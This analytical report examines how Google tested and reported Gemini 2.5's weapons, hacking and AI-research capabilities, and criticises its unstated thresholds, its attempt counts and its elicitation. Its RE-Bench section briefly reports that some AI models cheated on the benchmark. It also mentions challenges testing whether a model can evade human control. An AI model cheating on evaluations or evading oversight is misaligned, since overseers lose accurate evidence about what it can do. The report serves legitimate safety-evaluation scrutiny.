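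Google's verdict depends mainly on the bottleneck stages. Google does not say how many there are, how many the model helped with, or how often an answer must be right to count as consistent. It also writes in the verdict that the model does not get through "key bottleneck stages", but in the results that it does not get through "all key bottleneck steps". Under the second wording, a model that got a novice past four of five bottlenecks would still be below the level.

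The word "consistently" also sets a different standard from the one Google uses elsewhere. In the same report's hacking tests, Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds once in as many as 50 attempts, whereas in the weapons tests it treats unreliable success as a reason for reassurance.

There is a fair argument for treating the two differently, but Google does not make it. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked and can try again. A novice growing a pathogen could not tell a good answer from a bad one beforehand and might learn only after weeks that one instruction was wrong, so an unreliable assistant is less useful to them. Google would need to make this argument, because a patient user with several attempts might gain a good deal from a model that is right half the time.

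In the May card, Google also says that the March version of the model did not reach an early warning alert threshold in this area, and that it had set those thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs. But its reasons explain only why the model is below the CCL. Google also says that the model gave "technically precise and potentially actionable" answers in some domains and might lower barriers at several stages. Such a model could well be below the CCL, but Google gives no further reason to think it was also below a much lower threshold. Nor does it say whether the threshold is a test score, an expert rating or some mixture, though for its test of AI research skills it explains that the threshold is a particular average score, set above human performance. Google later reported an early warning on weapons knowledge for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a more capable version of the model.

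### How much Google published about the expert assessment

The open-ended questions covered separate steps of a longer process. A non-expert might ask some of them, while others needed a PhD and years of experience to ask or answer. They varied in the kind of attacker, equipment and intended harm they described. Experts judged how accurate, complete and usable the answers were. Google says this method shows a model's progress in more detail than multiple-choice scores can, which is a good reason to prefer it. A written answer to a realistic question is also closer to what an attacker would ask for.

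Google's assessment is also harder for readers to check. The STREAM standard, the reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, formally applies only to benchmarks, but its questions about tests graded by human experts suit Google's assessment well.

| What a reader would want to know | What Google says |
|---|---|
| How many questions the model answered | Nothing |
| Who graded the answers | "Domain experts", without their number, qualifications or employer |
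| How they graded them | On qualities such as accuracy, completeness and actionability, with no scale or scoring guide |
| How often the graders agreed | Nothing |
| What a typical question looks like | A general description, but no example |
| What the results are compared with | The answers of earlier Gemini models to the same prompts |
| Whether safeguards were active | Nothing |
| What result would have changed the verdict | Nothing |

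Because the experts reused their earlier prompts, they could see how the answers had changed between generations. But a prompt that suited Gemini 1.5 may not show everything Gemini 2.5 can do, and Google does not describe any attempt to find better ones. The weapons section has no equivalent to the hacking section's paragraph on elicitation, which covers the tools Google gave the model and the number of attempts.

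If the experts tested the model with its normal safety training, some of its failures at the bottlenecks may have been refusals rather than gaps in its knowledge. Google does not say whether it tested a version that did not refuse.

Google also left chemistry out of this assessment, which covers biological, radiological and nuclear questions. Google says it does not currently run its own open-ended chemical tests, so its only internal evidence on chemical weapons is the 408 multiple-choice chemistry questions in WMDP, on which the model scored around expert level or above. Its verdict still covers chemical weapons, and for these Google relies on outside groups that it paid to test the model.

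### What the outside testers found

Google's June report briefly describes the outside testers' work. One group tested chemical and biological risks by having specialists in biology, chemistry, logistics and other subjects play attackers with a defined mission and limited time and resources. The specialists questioned the model to build a workable plan, which the group then graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. This is a more realistic test than a benchmark, because the model has to help with a whole plan rather than answer isolated questions. The testers found that the model was often accurate and sometimes detailed, but that its steps were "too broad and high level to enable a malicious actor".

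Another group tested radiological and nuclear risks using single questions and longer, targeted conversations. It judged the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on. Google notes that this group did not measure uplift, meaning how much the answers would help someone.

These findings support Google's conclusion, and they are the only published evidence from open-ended testing on chemistry. But they don't quite match the internal results, because Google's own experts found some answers precise and "potentially actionable", while the outside groups found the model's help too general or too thin. The useful answers may have concerned a stage or domain that the outside groups did not test. Or Google's experts, who had questioned earlier models, may have asked better questions, in which case the outside groups underestimated the model. The outside groups also tested the 05-06 version,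 whereas the internal results in the May card come from the 03-25 version. Google does not discuss the difference.

Google wrote this summary of the outside groups' work itself and did not publish their reports. Its account of the chemical and biological testing does not separate the two, so readers cannot tell how much of the testing concerned chemical weapons or what the testers found about them.

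### How Google's reporting compares with its rivals'

Reed and colleagues' study is the most systematic attempt to grade what Google published on this subject. They used the STREAM checklist to grade it alongside the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, ranging from the threat a test is meant to address to how the developer interprets the results. For each benchmark, the analysts rated every applicable criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. A partial rating required a specified minimum of information. For most tests, two analysts worked independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They sent draft ratings to each company's safety team and invited objections before finalizing them.

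No Gemini test met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, even counting partial ratings. The best-reported test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the o3 report met 11 of 20. Only Google gave labelled margins of error for its virology scores, but Anthropic and OpenAI both included human scores for the same test, which Google left out.

Several features of the study call for caution about the exact figures:

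- Because they were short of time, only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, although all three authors then discussed it in detail.
- STREAM gives credit only for information in a single document. A developer that cites a benchmark's own paper for the number of questions gets nothing for that. The authors date the Gemini report to 27 June, the date of the last model card, so anything that Google put only in its technical report would not have counted.
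- All three graders had also helped to write the standard. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their ratings.

None of this is likely to close the gap between 5 of 19 and 11 of 20. A more basic limitation is that the study leaves out human uplift trials and red teaming, and grades only the multiple-choice benchmarks for Gemini. Google's low score therefore covers the evidence that matters least to its conclusion, while the expert assessment, which matters most, is ungraded. McCaslin and colleagues also warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe, because a developer can describe a bad test clearly.

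The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, took a milder view in a July 2025 comparison of seven developers. It rated Google's weapons reporting as having a "moderate level of detail", the same as OpenAI's and below Anthropic's. It found minimal detail from Meta and no such testing reported by DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. It also credited Google with some comparison to human performance. That looks like a mistake, because Google's chart compares only Gemini models, and Reed and colleagues, like Stein-Perlman, say that human scores are missing. The ranking is still useful because it shows that Google published weapons tests for critics to examine, while several rivals published none.

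### What would have changed Google's mind?

Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, and in 2025 he started a second site about their tests for dangerous capabilities. He raised the objection about interpretation in June, four months before Reed and colleagues published their comparison. His general complaint is that developers report strong scores and call the model safe without connecting the two. He thinks this applies most to biological threats and hacking.

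He also criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic. He writes that OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat experts on three of its four biology tests and nearly saturated the fourth, but never explained why it thought the model lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not say what they meant or which ones its conclusion depended on.

He objects that Google bases its conclusion about Gemini on the bottleneck stages, shares results only from the six multiple-choice tests, and gives no human comparison. Readers cannot tell whether Google believes that its model is weaker than a human expert, that it would be safe even if it were stronger, or both.

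The later expert comparison makes it hard for Google to hold the first position, at least for the skills that the benchmarks test. The second position, that the model is accurate and detailed but does not get an attacker past the hard parts, is closer to what Google wrote. That position is reasonable. People who doubt that AI makes bioweapons much easier to build often make a similar case, as Ho and Berg describe. They stress that laboratory skill comes from practice, and that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. If they are right, a text-only model could outscore every virologist without bringing an attack much closer.

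But that argument would apply to any chatbot, however knowledgeable. Google cannot rely on it fully, because Google defines a CCL that a model could reach by assisting with scientific procedures. So Google must expect its experts to conclude, at some level of performance, that a model gets people past the bottlenecks. Stein-Perlman complains that Google has not said what that level is.

He adds that it "should be easy" for the companies to explain how they interpret results and what would change their minds. This is easy for a benchmark, and McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Before the test, the developer declares that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A score of 60% or more would be some evidence that it can, and would lead to further tests. The developer also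 says its main doubt is that about 30% of the questions concern techniques an attacker would probably not use.

Such a rule is harder to write for an expert assessment. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have good reasons to weigh all their evidence together rather than use fixed cut-offs, since nobody is sure how much weight each test deserves. They suggest that a developer could instead publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, and revise it as it learns more. For example, Google could have written that it would consider the alert threshold reached if its experts found the model reliable at any one bottleneck. That would commit Google to very little, but readers would know what "consistently" meant.

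None of the three developers gave conditions of this kind for their overall conclusions. Anthropic came closest by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how it would combine the results. OpenAI said in its safety policy that it uses "indicative thresholds" but did not include them in its report.

### Could publishing the thresholds help attackers?

Google doesn't explain in the weapons sections why it left out its thresholds. The most likely defence is that details of a weapons test could help someone misuse the model, which is partly right. A list of the bottleneck stages would show an attacker which problems to solve, and naming the domains where the model's answers were "potentially actionable" would show them where to start asking. Google was right to withhold this information, and McCaslin and colleagues don't ask for it. They consider detailed information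 about completing critical parts of an attack hazardous.

Ho and Berg accept that the trade-offs are difficult, but they think the risk of helping attackers is "unlikely to be the full story". Companies also omit details that seem harmless, such as who did the testing and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's ability. Ho and Berg point out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger would mean extra safety work.

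In Google's case, a good deal could have been published safely:

- the benchmark scores that would have triggered the early warning, if there were any, and when Google chose them
- the scores of human experts, which were already public
- how many experts and questions the open-ended assessment involved, and how often the experts agreed
- how many bottleneck stages Google recognises and how many the model helped with, without naming any of them
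- an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI had published in 2024

Anthropic published thresholds for its weapons tests, and outsiders found problems with them, which suggests what the public would gain from such details. Ho and Berg noticed that in one trial, where people using only the internet scored 25%, Anthropic's threshold was a fivefold improvement. That would be a score of 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores. Stein-Perlman called the thresholds for two of Anthropic's tests "absurd". Google's thresholds may be better or worse than these, but outsiders cannot check them unless Google publishes them.

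For the parts that must stay secret, Google could have used the independent check that McCaslin and colleagues recommend. It already worked with outside groups, but they used their own methods, so their findings are a second opinion on the model and not a check of Google's assessment. In August 2025 Google said that the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing Gemini 2.5, but did not say what the institute had examined. If the institute had briefly stated that it had read the expert assessment and agreed that the model did not get past the bottlenecks, readers would not have had to rely on Google's word alone, and attackers would have learned nothing useful.

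## Did the hacking tests support Google's conclusion?

Google published more numbers about hacking than about weapons. In a hacking test the model either gets into the system or fails, so Google could count its successes. It applied the results to two critical capability levels (CCLs): Cyber Autonomy 1, which covers cheap attacks on weakly defended organisations, and Cyber Uplift 1, which covers help that makes major attacks ten times cheaper.

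In May and June 2025, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below both levels. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, gives the same conclusion for the more capable version of the model. Google also reported that both models had passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1, the only alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed.

### How the tests work

Google used two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player hacks into a simulated server to find hidden information. It rates a challenge easy if a college student should be able to solve it, medium if a graduate student should, and hard if an experienced security professional should.

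The older set, the autonomous offence suite, has 102 challenges. The easy ones come from a public collection called InterCode-CTF, Google wrote the medium ones, and the hard ones come from Hack the Box, a website where people practise hacking. Google uses this suite only for Cyber Autonomy 1, because it doesn't cover every stage of an attack.

The newer set, the key skills benchmark, is meant to fill that gap, and Google uses it as a stand-in for Cyber Uplift 1. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind built it. The researchers studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware. They then identified the stages that take attackers the most time, money or expertise, and picked 50 challenges that test the skills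 needed for those stages. The challenges came from the unpublished library of the company Pattern Labs, so models are unlikely to have been trained on them. Two of the 50 only check that the model can follow instructions, which is presumably why Google scores 48.

| Version of the model | When Google published the scores | Autonomous offence suite (easy, medium, hard) | Key skills benchmark (easy, medium, hard) | Attempts at each challenge |
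|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, 03-25 | 9 May | 75/76, 10/13, 1/13 | 6/8, 11/28, 4/12 | Not given |
| 2.5 Pro, 05-06 | 9 May | No result | 5/8, 13/28, 4/12 | Not given |
| 2.5 Pro, up to 06-05 | 17 June | 74/76, 11/13, 1/13 | 7/8, 14/28, 6/12 | 5–30 on the offence suite, 30–50 on key skills |
| 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August | 73/76, 13/13, 3/13 | 6/8, 17/28, 4/12 | 10–20 on the offence suite, 32–50 on key skills |

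After the June report, Google made a few of the key skills challenges more realistic, which also made them harder and lowered the older models' scores. Deep Think solved four hard challenges on this altered test. The June version of 2.5 Pro solved six on the original, so the scores don't show that Deep Think was worse at hacking. Google says Deep Think did better than the 2.5 Pro models on the altered test.

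### Does failing the hard challenges rule out Cyber Autonomy 1?

By June the older suite was of little use for comparing Gemini 2.5 with earlier generations. Google wrote that the easy and medium challenges had become too easy and the Hack the Box ones remained too difficult. The suite could still help rule out a capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 12 of the 13 hard challenges, which is fair evidence that it couldn't do a professional hacker's work unaided.

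However, Cyber Autonomy 1 covers attacks on organisations with limited security, and Google doesn't explain why an attacker would need professional skill to break into one. The May card says only that its hardest challenges are "actually representative of the difficulty of real-world scenarios". If a graduate student's skills are enough against a weak target, the medium challenges are the better test. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10 of those 13 in the spring, and Deep Think solved them all.

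Google could reasonably defend its verdict by arguing that a complete attack requires many steps to succeed, though it doesn't make this argument. A model that succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time will complete all five only about a third of the time. Google claims that poor results on the suite rule out full automation, but the definition gives full automation only as an example of how a model might cut costs. A model that handled most of an attack and left the two hardest steps to a person might also cut the cost drastically.

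### Which score set off the alert?

In the May card, Google says that the model's performance was "strong enough" to pass the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1, and that a revision in the next few months might reach the level itself. Google doesn't say what the threshold was or which score passed it. Stein-Perlman inferred in May that the model "apparently" passed it by solving four of the 12 hard challenges on the key skills benchmark.

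The other published scores are consistent with his inference. By Google's reasoning, the trigger can't have come from the older suite alone, since that suite provides little evidence about uplift. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model from the previous generation, solved one of the 12 hard challenges when Rodriguez and colleagues tested it. Google doesn't state that the 2.0 models stayed below the threshold, but it says their results made it confident that 2.5 would not reach a CCL, and it draws that kind of inference only from models that stay below the threshold. Every Gemini 2.5 model that met the threshold solved at least four hard challenges.

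The same scores fit other explanations equally well. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 4 of the 28 medium challenges and the March version of 2.5 Pro solved 11, so a threshold anywhere from 5 to 11 medium challenges would have triggered the alert at the same point. So would a threshold on the total, which rose from 9 to 21 out of 48. Even if Google counted only hard challenges, the threshold could have been two, three or four. The alert shows that the threshold was no higher than the March version's score, but not how much lower it was.

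Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives some support to the idea that the hard challenges were what counted, since Google writes that Gemini 3 Pro passed the threshold by solving 11 of the 12. But the framework had changed by then, and the threshold may have changed with it. Google may also never have set a numerical threshold for Gemini 2.5. It explains the alert as a forecast about future revisions, which could be an expert judgement based on all the results.

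If Stein-Perlman was right, Gemini 2.5 Pro barely met the threshold in May and exceeded it by two hard challenges in June. Google has never said how many more the model could solve before it reached the CCL.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds on at least one attempt, so the score depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a challenge on 10% of its tries, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so with ten attempts Google would count the challenge as solved about 65% of the time. With 50 attempts, that rises to about 99.5%. In general, if the model succeeds on a fraction p of its tries and gets n independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

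| Success rate on a single try | Counted as solved with 10 attempts | With 30 attempts | With 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 99.5% |

The effect is largest for challenges at the edge of a model's ability. If a model had a 2% chance of solving each of the 12 hard challenges on any one attempt, it would solve about two of them on average with ten attempts each. With 50 attempts each, the same model would solve between seven and eight, more than tripling its score.

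Google's May card didn't say how many attempts the models got in its hacking tests, and Stein-Perlman had heard only that it was at least ten. Google first published the numbers in June, but they were inconsistent: the text gives a range of 10 to 50, while a chart caption mentions as few as five. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30 to 50 attempts at each key skills challenge, and the other models in the same chart got 10 to 30. Google says the 2.5 models show "significant increases in capability" over Gemini 2.0, but some of that increase could be due to the extra attempts. Google had also left out five challenges for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

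The rise from four hard challenges solved in May to six in June has the same problem. The model may have improved, Google may have given it more tries, or the rise may be due to chance, since two challenges is a small difference in a set of 12. Without the May figure, nobody outside Google can tell which explanation is right.

The comparison between Deep Think and 2.5 Pro is more reliable. Google gave Deep Think 50 attempts at each hard key skills challenge, the same number as the 2.5 Pro models, and tested them all on the altered set. On Hack the Box, Deep Think had ten attempts per challenge, but Google had reported only a range of attempts across the whole suite for 2.5 Pro. Deep Think solved three challenges and 2.5 Pro solved one, so the difference could overstate or understate the improvement.

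Allowing repeated attempts is still a reasonable method, because an attacker can run a model many times at little cost. Stein-Perlman criticises other companies for allowing only one attempt in their tests of AI research skills. He agrees with Anthropic's past argument that if a model passes a task 10% of the time, it can probably be improved to pass much more often. More attempts make a model look more capable, so allowing them is the cautious choice for a safety test. Doing so may exaggerate the danger, because failed attempts on a real network can alert the defenders, while a simulated server lets the model start again.

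### Did Google get the best out of the model?

Stein-Perlman changed his emphasis between May and June. In May he wrote that Google had not backed up its claim that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. He thought the tests seemed good but suspected that Google had done a poor job of drawing out what the model could do. The card said almost nothing about prompts, tools or attempts, except that Google had barred internet access for security reasons. He expected the model to do much better with better supporting software, perhaps well enough to count as dangerous.

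In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, dated 9 June, he accepted that the reported results were "low enough to suggest" that the model was safe. He still objected that Google had not said what its thresholds were or what would change its mind. He also repeated his complaint about elicitation, applying it to all three leading companies. The scores are reassuring only if the elicitation was adequate, so his May objection still limits how much his June concession supports Google's conclusion.

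Stein-Perlman cites Meta's hacking tests as an example of how misleading a score can be. Meta had used weak elicitation in some of the tests, and when other researchers repeated them with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but he objects that Meta treated a low score as proof that the model lacked the ability, when it could do the tasks.

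Eight days after his June post, Google published the higher score of six hard challenges solved and, for the first time, a paragraph on elicitation. It had used "a simple harness", software that prompts the model to plan, lets it run commands and Python scripts, and tells it to adjust its plan. This answers part of the May complaint, since the model evidently had tools and many attempts. But Rodriguez and colleagues list more complex systems for the same kind of work, with more tools or several models working together, including Google's own Project Naptime. Google doesn't say whether it tried any such system on Gemini 2.5, so the scores may still be well below what a skilled team could get from the model.

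### Testing a model alone when the risk is a person with a model

The key skills benchmark also has a weakness that better elicitation wouldn't fix. It tests the model working alone, but Cyber Uplift 1 is about how much the model helps an attacker who may already be skilled. When Rodriguez and colleagues looked at why Gemini 2.0 Flash failed, they often found simple slips, such as the wrong option in a command or an invented parameter. A human hacker might correct such a mistake in seconds, but it can end the attempt when the model works alone. A model could therefore fail many hard challenges alone and still save an expert a lot of time.

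Google could measure uplift by comparing hackers who have the model with hackers who don't. Rodriguez and colleagues list such "uplift studies" among the usual ways to test a model, but Google reports none for Gemini 2.5. Google acknowledges that "even partial automation" of the key skills could make sophisticated attacks cheaper, so the model's failure on some challenges doesn't rule out uplift.

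The published scores also don't show which skills the model has. Google designed the benchmark around four: reconnaissance, tool development, tool use, and operational security (staying hidden). Rodriguez and colleagues broke down Gemini 2.0 Flash's results by skill and found that it succeeded 40% of the time on operational security but only about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. For Gemini 2.5, Google gives results only by difficulty, so readers can't tell whether the hard challenges it solved were spread across the skills or concentrated in one. That matters because an attacker would gain more from a model that was strong at the most expensive stage of an attack.

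The outside testers that Google hired addressed the question more directly. According to Google's June report, they built simulated company networks with software flaws, incomplete information and active defences, and tested whether the model improved attackers' skills and whether it sped up repetitive work. They found Gemini 2.5 Pro a capable model for security tasks, with a "marked increase in ability" over Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google gives no figures and doesn't report the testers' view on how much the model would reduce the cost of an attack. As Google summarises it, the hacking result is not reassuring, unlike the outside findings on weapons. For Deep Think, interim results showed abilities similar to those of earlier models, and Google said that testing would continue.

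### What happened after the alert

In May, Google said it was putting in place the response plan its framework requires, which included testing models more often and speeding up work on protections. In June, it repeated this and added that no model had reached the CCL in the additional tests. By August, Google said it had "deployed mitigations" and was still testing more often.

Google reran the key skills benchmark on the 05-06 version and later ran both sets of tests on the June version and on Deep Think. Retesting was necessary because the continuity assumption no longer covers later models once one has passed the alert threshold. The warning had been about revisions in the following months, and by mid-June Google had released two more versions of 2.5 Pro to the public. Continuing to release them was consistent with the framework, which doesn't require a pause when a model passes the alert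 threshold.

But Google didn't publish the plan or say who approved it or what "more frequently" meant. It also didn't name any protections against hacking. The Deep Think card describes safeguards against weapons misuse at length, including two levels of usage monitoring and the power to disable accounts, but has only one sentence on hacking. Outsiders can see that Google tested the model again, but they can't judge whether the protections would stop anyone.

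### What would have let a reader check the verdict?

Google said it placed the model below Cyber Uplift 1 because the model struggled with the hard challenges. In May, when the model had solved 4 of 12, Google wrote that it struggled with "most" of them. In June, when it had solved 6, Google changed "most" to "many". Google reached the same conclusion both times and gave no score that would have changed it.

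Later evidence suggests that no score on those 12 challenges would have changed Google's conclusion. When Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them in November, Google still placed it below the CCL because it had completed none of 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks. That may well have been the right decision, since the older challenges each test a single task. But by the same reasoning, Gemini 2.5 could have solved the challenges it failed and still been below the CCL, even though Google had used those failures to justify its verdict.

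The Deep Think card is the first in which Google explains who decides whether a model has reached the CCL. Security experts make that judgment after the tests by reviewing the scores and the records of individual attempts. They can notice things that a total would miss, such as a model that failed only because of a typing error. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for hacking "can be challenging". Even so, a company can state a provisional rule before it tests.

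Google could have said, for example, that it would rule out Cyber Uplift 1 if a model solved fewer than six of the 12 hard challenges with 50 attempts at each, and that it would test whole attacks if the score was higher. Six is an invented number, and Google might have had good reasons to choose another. With such a rule, a reader could have checked the May verdict once Google gave the number of attempts, and would have known that the June score called for harder tests.

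An estimate of costs would be a better check, because the CCL is defined by cost. Suppose the stages that Gemini could handle make up 70% of the cost of an attack. Even if the model made those stages free, the attacker would still pay the other 30%, so the total would fall by a factor of about three, well short of the factor of ten that the CCL requires. To reach that threshold, a model would have to take over stages that account for at least 90% of the cost. If Google's experts had reasoned this way, their conclusion would be much more believable than it is when based on a count of failed challenges.

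Rodriguez and colleagues proposed almost exactly this in March 2025, the month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wanted to combine the test results into a "cost differential score" for each model, and had already asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. Google used their benchmark to test Gemini 2.5 but did not publish such a score for it.

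## Did the AI research and deception tests support Google's conclusion?

Google used one benchmark to judge whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could speed up or take over AI research, and two small sets of challenges to judge whether it could evade human control. It concluded that the model was below every critical capability level (CCL) and alert threshold in both areas. The score on the AI research benchmark rose about fivefold between the first version of the model card with results and the 9 May version, and Google's conclusion did not change.

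### What RE-Bench measures

The Research Engineering Benchmark, or RE-Bench, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. It has seven machine learning tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. In one, the model has to make a training script run faster without changing the AI model it produces. Google ran five of the tasks and left out the two that need internet access, which it also barred in the hacking tests.

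The tasks are scored differently, so METR converts each result to a common scale. In June Google gave the formula as (y − yₛ) / (yᵣ − yₛ), where y is the model's result, yₛ is the result of a poor but working solution that the model starts from, and yᵣ is the result of a good solution by the task's designer. A score of 0 means the model did not improve on the starting solution, and 1.0 means it did as well as the designer. If the starting solution earns 20 points and the designer's earns 60, a model that earns 50 has a normalised score of 0.75.

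Google wrote in the May card that the model's best attempts sometimes matched or beat the designer's solution but were still "some distance from human experts", so the experts evidently scored above 1.0. Google took the experts' scores from METR's original study and cautioned that its own scores were not precisely comparable because it ran the tasks on different infrastructure.

### How the score rose from 0.15 to 0.96

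| Published (2025) | Version of the model | RE-Bench result | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version with results, probably 28 April | 2.5 Pro, 03-25 | About 0.15 | One attempt at each task |
| 9 May | 2.5 Pro, 03-25 | 0.73 | Several attempts, by METR's method |
| 17 June | 2.5 Pro, up to 06-05 | 50% to 125%, with no average | The best runs, compared with the best expert solutions |
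| 1 August | 2.5 Deep Think | 0.96 | Several attempts, by METR's method |

The first figure comes from Stein-Perlman, who wrote in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Google had at first counted a single attempt and later recalculated the score. Google explained the change in one sentence on 9 May, saying it had corrected the chart and the table using METR's methodology.

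Google described the method in June. The model gets 32 hours for each task, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. For the shorter runs, Google ran the model 64 times, repeatedly drew random samples of 43 from those runs, and took the highest score in each sample. For one task, Google used the average instead, because the model isn't shown its score and so couldn't pick its best attempt to submit.

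As in the hacking tests, counting only the best attempt can greatly raise the score. Suppose a model scores 0.75 on one run in ten and 0.08 on the rest, for an average of about 0.15. The chance that at least one of 43 runs scores 0.75 is 1 − 0.9⁴³, or about 99%, so its best-of-43 score is about 0.74. This is almost exactly the rise Google reported, but in this example it comes entirely from counting the best run, with no improvement in the model.

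The new method makes more sense for this purpose because, as Stein-Perlman argues, people who use a model for research can often make several attempts and keep the best. It also makes cheating a bigger concern, since a single run that exploits a flaw in the task would set the whole score. Google read the best, middle and worst runs in May and found no cheating. In August it also checked Deep Think's runs, because other models had cheated on RE-Bench.

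Elicitation, or how well testers draw out a model's abilities, affects these results too. Stein-Perlman's example is Claude Sonnet 3.6, which scored 0.21 on part of RE-Bench when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. Google used METR's supporting software with few changes, which is some reason to trust Google's figures.

### Can 0.73 and "10-30%" both be right?

Google's May card gives 0.73 in its table, but Google also wrote there that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" on average. If both figures measured the same thing, the experts would have scored between about 2.4 and 7.3 on the normalised scale. That is hard to reconcile with the June report, in which the model's best runs earned at least half the score of the best expert solutions.

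The two figures are compatible if the percentage describes a typical single attempt and 0.73 describes the best of many. If the average attempt scored about 0.15, it would be 10–30% of expert performance if experts scored between 0.5 and 1.5. Google's note on the corrections mentions only the chart and the table, so Google probably wrote the sentence for the earlier version of the card and left it unchanged when it corrected the numbers.

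Even if the sentence has a harmless explanation, it matters because Google relied on it. In May, Google ruled out one of the two research CCLs, citing the model's "poor median performance" relative to experts. It corrected the score to count the best of many attempts but based its conclusion on the median.

By June, Google had removed the percentage and, in its summary, changed "much lower than the human baseline" to "lower". It also explained for the first time that its alert threshold was a specific average score across all the challenges. But the June report gives neither that score nor the model's average, only the range of the model's best runs and a chart of results by challenge.

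The missing average also makes the August result harder to interpret. Google says Deep Think performed "broadly similarly" to 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, although 0.96 is almost a third higher than 0.73. The June version of 2.5 Pro may have already closed most of that gap. Or Google may have thought the difference too small to matter when the model does better on some tasks and worse on others.

### How the conclusion depends on the threshold

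Google wrote in August that Deep Think's performance "falls short of our alert threshold", but again did not give the threshold. If it was 0.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been 0.07 below it in May, and Deep Think would have passed it in August and set off an early warning. Google would then have needed a response plan, as it did for hacking. If the threshold was 1.2, neither model came close, and Deep Think would have needed a score a quarter higher to reach it.

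Readers of the May card could not choose between these. In the June report, Google says it set the threshold above human performance because the tasks need little background knowledge and take limited time, so it expected AI systems to match people on them early. If experts score above 1.0, the threshold must be higher still, and the invented 0.8 is too low.

Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro supports the same conclusion. Google says that this model did better on RE-Bench than the 2.5 models but was still "substantially below" the alert threshold. Unless Google had raised the threshold in the meantime, the threshold must have been well above 0.96. On this evidence, Google was probably right, by its own rule, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the alert threshold for full automation of AI research (Machine Learning R&D Autonomy 1).

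Google's argument for a high threshold is reasonable, since a research project that takes months involves choosing problems and coping with unclear results, and RE-Bench tests neither. But the argument doesn't establish how high the threshold should be. It could justify 1.1 or 3, and a company that never publishes the number can always find that its latest model is below it. Google also doesn't say whether it set the threshold before or after it changed the scoring method, which matters because the same number is much harder to reach with one attempt than with 43.

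### The inability argument for faster research

Google acknowledged that it had no test for its other research CCL, Machine Learning R&D Uplift 1, at which a model might double the pace of AI progress. Instead, it made what it called an inability argument, based on RE-Bench. It reasoned that a model that substantially speeds up research must be able to do at least some research tasks well. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on small, well-defined ones, Google concluded that the model probably could not automate or greatly assist any significant part of the research process.

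This form of argument is sound, and it is convincing at 0.15, but it works only if the model fails. At 0.73 the model achieves about three-quarters of the improvement that the designer's solution does, and at 0.96 it nearly matches the designer, so it no longer does badly on the tasks.

In June Google stopped citing poor performance and argued instead that the model probably could not speed up AI research because it had not reached the alert threshold for *automating* it. It used the same reasoning for Deep Think. But Google had set that threshold above human performance, so a model that exactly equalled human experts on every RE-Bench task would be below it. By Google's argument, that model probably could not give significant help with any significant part of AI research. This seems implausible, since a research team with unlimited access to an assistant as good as an expert at several-hour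 engineering tasks would surely get more done.

Fully automating research also takes more ability than speeding it up. If a model did half of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take half the time, even if the model could do none of the people's share. A threshold designed to detect full automation is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can double the pace of research.

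An average score can also hide the abilities that matter most for uplift. In the June report, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best attempts beat the best expert solution on two of the five challenges. One challenge required it to build a language model without basic operations such as division, and it borrowed an idea from an older design in the research literature. Google commented that "creativity is substituted by knowledge". A researcher can use a model only for what it does well, so strong results on two challenges may provide more uplift than middling results on all five.

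Google's conclusion may still have been right. AI researchers spend much of their time on things that RE-Bench leaves out, and most of their problems don't come with a score that lets a model pick its best attempt. Doubling the pace of the whole field is also a very large effect. But these arguments don't rely on the benchmark. If RE-Bench is too easy for a high score to mean much, a score near 1.0 leaves the uplift question open, and Google needed other evidence. For example, it could have timed its own researchers with and without the model, or asked them which tasks they had handed over to it.

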